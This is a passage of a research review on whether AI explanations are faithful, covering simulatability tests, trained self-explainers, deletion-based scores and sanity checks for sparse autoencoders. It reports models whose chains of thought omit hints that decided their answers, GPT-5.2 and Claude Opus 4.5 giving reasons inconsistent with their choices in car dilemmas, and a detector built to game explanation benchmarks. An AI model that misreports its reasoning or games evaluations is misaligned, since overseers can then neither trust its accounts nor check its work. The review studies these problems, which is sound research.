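Suppose an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.21, a reduction of 30%, so the NSG is 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores zero, and one that lowers it has a negative score. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy is already high without the explanation, since a rise from 0.95 to 0.96 gives an NSG of 0.20.

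The result also depends on the second question. If it is too different from the first, the observer has to guess what the model knows. Mayne and colleagues cite a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it compares their weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer would also need to know what it believes about dollar bills. Automatic edits can also create impossible cases. One earlier method produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

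### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues avoided such cases by pairing rows from six existing tables of data, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and employees who leave their jobs. They grouped numbers into ranges, turned each row into a short description, and paired rows that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to kill. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, and every question had two possible answers. Most of the inputs describe real cases, but the employee table is synthetic, and a program generated the car dilemmas.

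The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five language models served as observers. Without explanations, the observers correctly predicted between 64% and 75% of a model's answers on average. Explanations raised this by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-5.2 at 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.4%. Even the most helpful explanations removed only about a third of the observers' errors.

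Some errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To estimate how many, Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always knew the most likely answer. The observer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. So randomness accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

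They also checked whether the result depended on their choices. Three versions of the prompt gave Qwen 3 32B scores between 26% and 30%. Leaving out any one observer barely changed the ranking of the models. The explanations still helped when the observer's baseline didn't include the model's first answer. Raw chains of thought also helped, though less than the explanations written for users. The score fell as the two questions became less alike, as one would expect if an explanation describes how the model treats cases near the original.

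The strength of the observer mattered more. Calculated from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report for each observer, NSG was about a third for the three weaker observers and just under a quarter for the two stronger ones, though the stronger ones judged a smaller sample. Weak observers tended to predict a changed answer too often. In pairs where the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. Explanations may therefore help partly by correcting this tendency, and a person or a stronger model might gain less from them.

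The averages also combine tasks with very different results. The NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the explanations of Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means they made predictions of the model's behaviour less accurate.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

An explanation could help an observer without reflecting anything particular to the model that wrote it. It might simply point out which facts matter in a diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family:

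| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanations | Other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's focused on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. The second question gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

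Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations have a consistent advantage, but another model's explanation provides roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth does not require a model to observe its own computation. A model that judges employees mainly by how long they have stayed would probably also stress length of service when it writes about the case, because the same weights produce both the judgement and the explanation.

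Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge inside the network in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to answer questions about a target model's internals. In one task, they inserted a direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B into the fine-tuned model's input as if it were a token, and the model had to describe what activates that direction. They took the correct descriptions from existing labels for sparse autoencoder features.

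They tested the explainers on features left out of training, with another language model rating how well each description matched the label. They also tested them on whole activations, which no explainer had trained on. For these, they used each description to predict where the activation's direction would be active and calculated the correlation with its real activity. Both scores are out of 100:

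| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

As the explainer, the target did better than the unrelated model and the much larger relative, but its earlier version did just as well. Similar activations seem to be what matters, and the target is only the most obvious model to have them. Li and colleagues also find that explanations tend to be better when the explainer is more similar to the target. This is not self-explanation in the strict sense, because the explainer is a retrained copy and the target is left unchanged.

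Training a model to explain its own features also took much less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores. But these scores measure agreement with sparse autoencoder labels or with activity on sample texts, so a well-trained explainer can reproduce the weaknesses of such descriptions, including the omission of how a feature affects later parts of the network.

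In a second experiment, Li and colleagues avoided labels by testing predictions of behaviour. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, with the letter chosen at random, and trained explainers to predict whether the hint affected Qwen3-8B's answer and how. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 83.4% of cases, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B got both right in 8.9%. It predicted that the hint made a difference in 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that it did in about half.

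The trained copy also predicted the effects of replacing an activation inside the network more accurately than Llama did, getting 64.0% exactly right compared with 54.1%. Because these explanations predict the effect of an intervention, they can reveal differences in mechanism that new questions can't. Li and colleagues still say that people must check such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

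### Cues that explanations leave out

The hint experiment follows a series of tests that made many researchers distrust self-explanations. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts that biased models towards an answer, then checked whether the models mentioned these cues in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, using hints. According to Li and colleagues, those models failed to mention hints in their chains of thought even when the hints had determined their answers.

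Mayne and colleagues object that these tests become less informative as models learn to resist the cues, since a cue that doesn't change an answer provides no evidence about the explanation. This is a fair criticism, but explanations can leave out other influences too. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the manager was instead described as black and divorced, the model predicted that she earned less. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both changed together, so the example doesn't show which mattered, but an observer who relied on the explanation would have expected the same prediction.

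In one of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a reason that was inconsistent with their choice in a reversed version, which is worse than omitting a reason. Both let the car continue ahead, killing four men in it, instead of swerving into four women on a crossing. The stated reason was that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people, but both chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

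Mayne and colleagues report that, for ten of the models, all five observers were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases despite having the explanation. They call these cases "highly misleading". The name is a little too strong, because their definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so some cases may simply have been hard. In the income data, such failures were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts and aren't hiding prejudice.

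Success with one kind of self-explanation is also little evidence of success with another. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that could be checked. A model might have to edit a film review until its sentiment reversed, list the words without which nobody could tell the sentiment, or black out those words itself. The same model then classified the altered review in a new session, where it couldn't see its earlier answers. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacking out for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's edits worked only on film reviews, and its word lists worked only on two other tasks.

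These models are now old, so we can't infer from the results how reliable current ones are. The checks are also easy to pass with an unhelpful explanation. A model that blacked out the whole review would pass, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen. A test that rewards successful predictions on new cases would credit such an explanation only if it helped the observer make them.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

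*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't work for self-explanations. Most of these tests delete or change words in the input, and the paper raises three problems with this. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A trivial edit, such as deleting a comma, can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. And a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text, so it may still assign a sentiment to a review after every emotional word has been removed.

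The first two problems are serious for any test that uses each question only once. Repeating questions can measure the randomness, as Mayne and colleagues did for two models, and rewording them can measure the sensitivity to phrasing. The third problem is less damaging. If a model's explanation is that "boring" decided its answer, but it gives the same answer without any such words, there is reason to doubt the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that incomplete or artificial text can make a model refuse to answer or respond to accidental patterns. Pairing existing cases largely avoids these effects.

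They also argue that self-explanations are unlikely to be faithful because models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this is too sweeping, since a model can learn to report some facts about its internals, and learns to do so faster than an unrelated model does. But the poor results before training support the narrower claim that we shouldn't expect such reports from a model without that training.

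Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather ask whether self-explanations help people make decisions. A doctor could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis, and judge them on their merits without assuming they caused the answer. This resembles the pragmatic position, but they don't think usefulness can replace faithfulness, because acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe.

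### Right predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can score very well on familiar inputs and still give the wrong cause. Suppose a model calls a film review negative whenever it contains a low mark such as "3/10", but always explains its answer by whether the reviewer complains. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that complaints and low marks are both present or both absent in 95 of 100 reviews. An observer who believes the explanation then predicts 95 answers correctly. If the observer would have got 70 right without it, the NSG is (0.95 − 0.70) / 0.30, or about 0.83, more than twice the best score in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

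The observer gets the other five reviews wrong because they contain complaints without a low mark or a low mark without complaints. A random sample of real reviews contains few of these, so testing on real inputs, though realistic, rarely separates causes that usually occur together. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one or two features reduce the problem, since they include cases where one feature changes and the features that usually change with it don't. But they can't reveal the influence of anything outside the table. For example, the model that preferred option B whatever it said about throw-ins would look consistent in a test that always listed the options in the same order.

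Defenders of the predictive view can reply that this explanation fails by their own standard once the test includes the right inputs. Mayne and colleagues describe the hidden-cue tests as a special case of their method, in which the two questions differ only by the cue. When two mechanisms agree on every input, as the two ways of handling "not bad" do, the test can include interventions on the network. If two explanations still make the same predictions about everything a user might do with the model, the user has no practical reason to prefer one.

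In practice, though, someone has to know which inputs to include.

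## Can explanation quality be compared between two models?

A company that shrinks a language model to save money may want to know whether the model's explanations have become less faithful. That requires a score that means the same thing for the original and the smaller model. This is the first point on which the four views disagree. People who decode models after training, or who build readable ones, need such a score to show that one model is easier to explain than another. Sceptics suspect that a difference in scores often comes from differences between the models other than explanation quality. Someone who only wants predictions can compare simulatability, but the result depends on the observer and the choice of questions.

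Many studies of changed models score explanations by deleting words.

### Two scores, worked on one review

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the two standard scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class on the text x, and let r be the tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

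sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the attribution is faithful, removing its top tokens should greatly lower the probability of the model's original prediction (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should lower it very little (low sufficiency).

Both scores depend on how many tokens count as the top ones, so researchers average over several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), a study of pruned models, used the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. The table applies the pruning study's cut-offs to a ten-word review, "The movie was boring and slow but visually quite ok", with invented numbers. The model's confidence in "negative" on the whole review is 0.90.

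| Top words | Confidence without them | Fall | Confidence with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| + slow | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| + but | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| + movie | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| + was | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Average | | 0.52 | | 0.01 |

The comprehensiveness of 0.52 and sufficiency of 0.01 are both good scores. The negative entries mean that the model is slightly more confident without "visually quite ok" in its input.

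The published formula also includes a step at which r is empty, and divides by six. For comprehensiveness this step adds zero, so the score becomes 2.60 / 6, or 0.43. Two studies could report 0.52 and 0.43 for the same explanation of the same model. Definitions vary in other ways too. Sun counts how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring the fall in probability, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the names of the two scores.

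### Equally good explanations with unequal scores

Suppose two models' explanations are scored with the same formula on the same two-class task. Removing the key words lowers model A's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 and model B's from 0.70 to 0.52, so their comprehensiveness scores are 0.40 and 0.18. A model with no information about the text would give each class 0.50. A's confidence started 0.45 above that level and B's started 0.20 above it, so removing the words eliminated 89% of A's margin and 90% of B's. By this measure, the key words matter about equally to both models, and A's explanation scores more than twice as high only because A was more confident at the start.

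Dividing by the confidence above chance removes this particular error, but it assumes that a model's confidence is at chance when a text has no clues. If B gives "negative" 0.60 on such a text, only 0.10 of its confidence came from the clues, and a drop of 0.18 would be an impossible 180% of that. Researchers would have to measure each model's confidence without clues, which is difficult because no text is free of clues for every model.

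Even when two models are equally confident, their explanation scores may not be comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that each take four features and output 1.0 when all four are present. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct attributions are the weights. Removing features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

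The best possible comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines features. If either "boring" or "slow" is enough for a negative verdict, removing one of them changes nothing, but if the verdict requires both, removing either one changes it. In another pair of toy models, Edin and colleagues found that the best possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 for a model of the first kind and 0.925 for one of the second.

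Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest that any order of deletion could achieve on that model and text:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then score 1. Edin and colleagues applied this to twelve classifiers built on small language models such as BERT and its variant RoBERTa. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first but poor for the second.

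Normalizing the scores often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues measured the change with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. For comprehensiveness, the correlation between the rankings of models before and after normalizing was between 0.25 and 0.93, depending on the dataset. For rankings of attribution methods within one model, it was between 0.81 and 0.99. So raw scores are much safer for choosing between LIME and SHAP on one model than for choosing between two models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had used raw scores to compare models.

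Finding the exact limits means trying every order in which the words can be deleted, and a 12-word text has 479 million such orders. An approximate search took about a minute per text for BERT with 100 tokens, but on one news dataset it had to track 200 times as many candidate orders to give stable results. Even with more computing, the highest score might come from an odd sequence of deletions that confuses the model, and the scale would then depend on how the model handles damaged text.

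### Damaged text

A review without its key words is unlike anything in ordinary training data, which can make a model's output for it partly arbitrary, as Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher "removes" a word by replacing it with a mask token. This training included no lone masks, so the classifier's output for one depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Every comprehensiveness score subtracts this output.

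Hase and colleagues tested how much a model's unfamiliarity with masked text affects explanation scores. They trained some BERT classifiers normally and others on both the original texts and copies with at least half of the words masked at random. Training on masked text lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, it lowered the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues think the lower scores are more meaningful, because unfamiliar text easily pushes an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. Someone who saw only the scores, however, would conclude that the models trained on masked text had less faithful explanations.

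Pruning or fine-tuning might likewise change how a model reacts to text with words removed while its normal behaviour stays much the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built an extreme case in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They added a detector to a film review classifier to recognize whether a text was whole, was missing the words the explanation ranked highest, or contained only those words. Whole texts went to the original classifier. For the others, the system returned whatever confidence would improve the scores. The comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the original classifier. Because the score can change this much while the explanations stay the same,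 a higher score is weak evidence that one model's explanations are better than another's.

The method of removal also affects the result. *ICE* (2026) compares two methods and finds that deletion makes explanations look more faithful than the other method does on short sentences about films, but less faithful on long reviews for most models. Hase and colleagues found that some replacements disturb an ordinary model far more than others, but that training on masked copies almost eliminates the difference.

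### Methods, labels and accuracy

Attribution methods disagree so much that the choice of method can matter more than the difference between models. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.82 for LIME and 0.34 for Integrated Gradients on the same ten BERT models. Some disagreement is unavoidable. In his thesis *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) proposes a requirement for attributions that looks reasonable and shows that it contradicts an established one. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP are also random, so two runs on the same model can rank the words differently.

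A method may also suit one model better than another. In the study by Edin and colleagues, the best method's normalized score was 0.75 on one BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same reviews. RoBERTa may be harder to explain, or it may fit existing methods' assumptions less well.

People can't reliably tell which list of words is the right explanation. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten reviews with five highlighted words each. In half of the reviews, the researchers had chosen the words at random from outside the real top five. Participants accepted the real explanations about 80% of the time, but also accepted the random ones about half the time.

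With generative models, the score also depends on how many tokens the label contains. If "negative" is a single token, its probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.60 when the key words are removed, giving a score of 0.30. If another model splits the word into two tokens and the probability of each falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the probability of the whole label falls from 0.81 to 0.36, giving a score of 0.45. Dividing by the total probability of all the allowed labels reduces this distortion but may not remove it, since the labels can differ in length. Tokenization affects the input too. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen-3 has about 152,000, so "the top 10% of tokens" can cover different amounts of the same text. Scoring whole words instead of tokens avoids this.

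Models also differ in accuracy. A classifier that has learned little may not rely on any particular words, and then no ranking of the words can score much better than a random one. In the ERASER benchmark, a weak model for judging clinical trial reports had comprehensiveness scores of −0.002 with attention, 0.006 with LIME and −0.001 with random rankings. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations in different languages, reports accuracy in every condition because readers might otherwise mistake a difference in accuracy for a difference in explanation quality.

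### How to design a fairer comparison

The simplest improvement is to change one thing at a time. Tropeano and colleagues start from five language models and remove attention layers one by one, up to 16 from each. They compare each pruned model with its original, using the same texts, prompts and attribution methods. If the scores change, removing the layers caused it. But the removal could have made the model less confident or changed how it reacts to damaged text, so this design alone doesn't show that its explanations became less faithful.

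Matching the models on loss or accuracy, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared circuits, prevents a weaker model from getting a worse explanation score merely because it is weaker. But two models that are each right on 90% of the texts may still disagree on up to 20% of them and differ in confidence on the rest. To match the models, researchers also have to make a second change besides the one they are studying, such as training one model for longer. If they keep only the texts that both models get right, their findings cover only easy texts.

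Training each kind of model several times from different random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. Hase and colleagues trained ten models of each kind and calculated their margins of error by resampling both the texts and the models. On one dataset, the best method's comprehensiveness was 0.56, plus or minus 0.10, so a difference of 0.05 between two single models would mean little. Repeating LIME on one model, as Tropeano and colleagues do with three seeds, takes less compute but measures only the randomness of LIME. Few groups can afford to train a large language model ten times, so most findings about large models concern particular trained copies.

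Because both models read the same texts, researchers can compare them with paired tests. For comprehensiveness, they take the difference between the two scores on each text and check whether the average difference is reliably above or below zero. For accuracy, Tropeano and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the texts that exactly one of the models gets right. Suppose that, out of 200 texts, the original model gets 12 right that the pruned model gets wrong, and the pruned model gets 4 right that the original gets wrong. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the drop of four percentage points in accuracy might be luck. Pairing keeps a few unusually hard texts from deciding the result, but it can't correct a biased score, and with enough texts a difference caused by that bias will be statistically significant.

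Another option is to compare the lists of top words, which avoids the confidence scale. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. "Boring, slow, but" and "boring, slow, ok" share two words out of four, so they score 0.5. If each list contains a random quarter of a long text, the expected score is about 0.14. The top of the scale also needs a reference point, because a randomized attribution method can score below 1 when it is run twice on the same model. *More Than Words* (2021) provides one by repeating each attribution ten times on the same model.

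Overlap shows whether two models receive similar explanations, but not whether either explanation is faithful. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a test in which high overlap between a model and a smaller model trained to imitate it counts as evidence of faithfulness. This test assumes that the smaller model uses the same words for the same reasons, but a study of compressed models has to find out whether it does. Training can also change the overlap. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that a special training method raised the similarity between models with different starting points from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56.

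A randomized network is a useful control because its explanations can't reflect anything that training put into the randomized part. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used one in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layers, and nearly always gave the same answers. They also took one classifier from each pair and replaced its last layers with random ones. The table shows the average similarity of the top quarter of words over four datasets and four types of model:

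| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With plain gradients, a trained classifier's explanations were as similar to those of a partly randomized copy as to those of its twin. Only SHAP showed a clear difference between the two cases. The result is less alarming than it looks, because the copy kept all the classifier's trained lower layers, while the twin's lower layers were trained separately. The gradients may mostly reflect those layers.

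Zafar and colleagues also deleted words until the answer changed. For the randomized BERT on film sentences, following SHAP's ranking took about half as many deletions as following a random one. A score better than random therefore doesn't show that an explanation reveals something the model learned. The explanation may still be faithful, since a randomized network also computes its answer from the words, and SHAP may describe that computation correctly.

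### Are larger models easier to explain?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared explanations across six models in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (April 2026). BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a text in both directions and pass the result to a classifier. Qwen and Llama are decoders, which read text from left to right and here answer a prompt that asks for a label.

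They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and altered each text in 18 ways, such as by adding typos, deleting or shuffling words, or translating it into German and back. Before and after each alteration, they deleted one word at a time to find the word whose deletion changed the model's confidence the most. The flip rate is the share of cases in which this top word changed.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same |
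|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | encoder | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen-2.5 | decoder | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1 | decoder | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-2.5 | decoder | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.1 | decoder | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The average falls 44%, from 0.149 at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion. The encoders do far worse than the decoders. Zhang and colleagues recommend decoders to organizations whose explanations must pass an audit.

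Parts of the design are good. The study used the same altered texts and attribution method for every model. The last column shows that changed answers don't account for the gap, and comparing the top five words instead of only the top one leads to the same conclusion.

The conclusion about encoders and decoders doesn't follow, though, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the largest encoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate architecture from size. The models also had different training data, and the encoders used a classifier while the decoders were prompted. Any of these differences could explain the result. A fairer test would include decoders with about 100 million parameters, or much larger encoders.

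The comparison by size is better because it can use models from one family. Llama's flip rate falls by 45% between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen's by 19% between 7 and 14 billion. But the comparison covers only two models per family and one trained copy of each. The margins of error for these drops come from resampling texts, so they don't include variation between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often a model's label was right, only how often it stayed the same. RoBERTa's label stayed the same in nearly every case, even though some alterations deleted a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would also produce this result, and its explanations would be of little interest. Reporting accuracy would rule out this possibility.

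The flip rate may treat the models unequally. The published formula identifies the top word by its position in the text. If an earlier word is deleted, "boring" moves from being the fourth word to the third, and the formula counts a flip even though "boring" is still the top word. The code may correct for this. Ties could instead lower the flip rate, since Zhang and colleagues suggest resolving them in favour of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that no single deletion changes its probability, all the words tie. The first word is then on top before and after nearly every alteration, so the explanation looks stable. Large decoders could plausibly behave this way on long reviews, where many words support the same prediction. Counting the ties would show whether this happened.

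As Zhang and colleagues say, a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. If an alteration changes which words the model relies on, a faithful explanation must change too. The study gives some reason to expect more stable explanations from larger Llama and Qwen models, but almost no reason to prefer one architecture to another or to think that larger models have more faithful explanations.

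### What a trustworthy measure would need

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs propose calling an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions. If the attribution predicts that removing "boring" will lower the model's confidence by 0.20 and it actually falls by 0.22, the error is 0.02. Comparing models by these errors, rather than by how far their confidence falls, would allow a confident model and a less confident one to score equally well. But the less confident model's confidence can't change much, so even a useless attribution would have small errors. The tolerance would therefore have to be proportional to how much each model's output normally changes.

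A fair comparison also requires that both models were trained in the same way to handle text with missing words. Most existing models had no such training, so researchers would have to train both on masked text first, and would then be studying slightly different models from the ones in use. The comparison should use whole words as the unit, and its result should hold for more than one way of removing words and more than one attribution method.

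New measures should also pass tests with known answers. The linear models of Edin and colleagues provide one, since two perfect explanations should receive the same score. The detector built by Hsia and colleagues provides another, since a score shouldn't rise when neither the predictions nor the explanations change. Researchers could also train pairs of real classifiers on texts in which only certain planted words determine the label, making one more confident than the other. A good measure would score the correct list of words equally on both. Nobody knows the correct list for a large language model, so a measure that passed these tests might still fail on one.

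## Do recovered features describe what training put into the model?

Researchers often give a sparse autoencoder's feature a label, such as "economic development", and test whether the label predicts which new passages activate the feature. They treat success as evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model learned, but this evidence is weak if labels predict activations just as well for networks that have learned nothing.

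### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. They made three random versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first used the weights the developers had saved before training. The second replaced every trained weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the weight's matrix. The third did the same but kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's vector, so the token "boring" had a different vector each time it appeared.

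They trained autoencoders at several layers of each version, sampled 100 features from each, and had Llama 3.1 70B label them. Llama then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

In the largest model, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's stayed near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations. The gap in label scores was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively poorly.

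Labels can fit a random network because its activations still carry information about the text. Suppose the token vectors are sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz, where z lists the coefficients. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The coefficients stay the same and only the directions change, so an autoencoder may still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than the layers' input, but they leave open which effect matters more.

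One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers", whether the passage was about abrasive papers, essays or a vehicle's documents. Its label describes written documents. Anyone with that label could find many of the passages that activate the feature just by looking for the word "papers".

Heap and colleagues looked for more abstract features by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the random versions, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens while still fitting their labels. Trained models therefore yield features that random ones don't, but the average label score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine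 control.

In a study of chess-trained transformers that Heap and colleagues cite, however, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs because rare words already correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the autoencoder random. Their dictionaries had 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder and trained the directions and activation thresholds. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity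 to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen autoencoders performed almost as well as fully trained ones. With one design, they captured 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. With another, their labels were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a causal test, which replaces the feature coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen autoencoder scored as high as 0.78, and the fully trained one scored between 0.72 and 0.74.

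Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, the soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound, because a unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along something it learned. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even the best match for a given feature among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1, much smaller than a learned component of 0.6.

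The fully frozen versions are a stricter control, and they did worse on two of the tests. They captured only 58 to 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the causal test, so training does have some effect on these scores. It made little or no difference on another test, which uses the single feature that best predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment. Accuracy was 70% with trained directions, 70% with random directions and 65% with a random encoder, where guessing would give 50%. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

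### Simple methods on the same tasks

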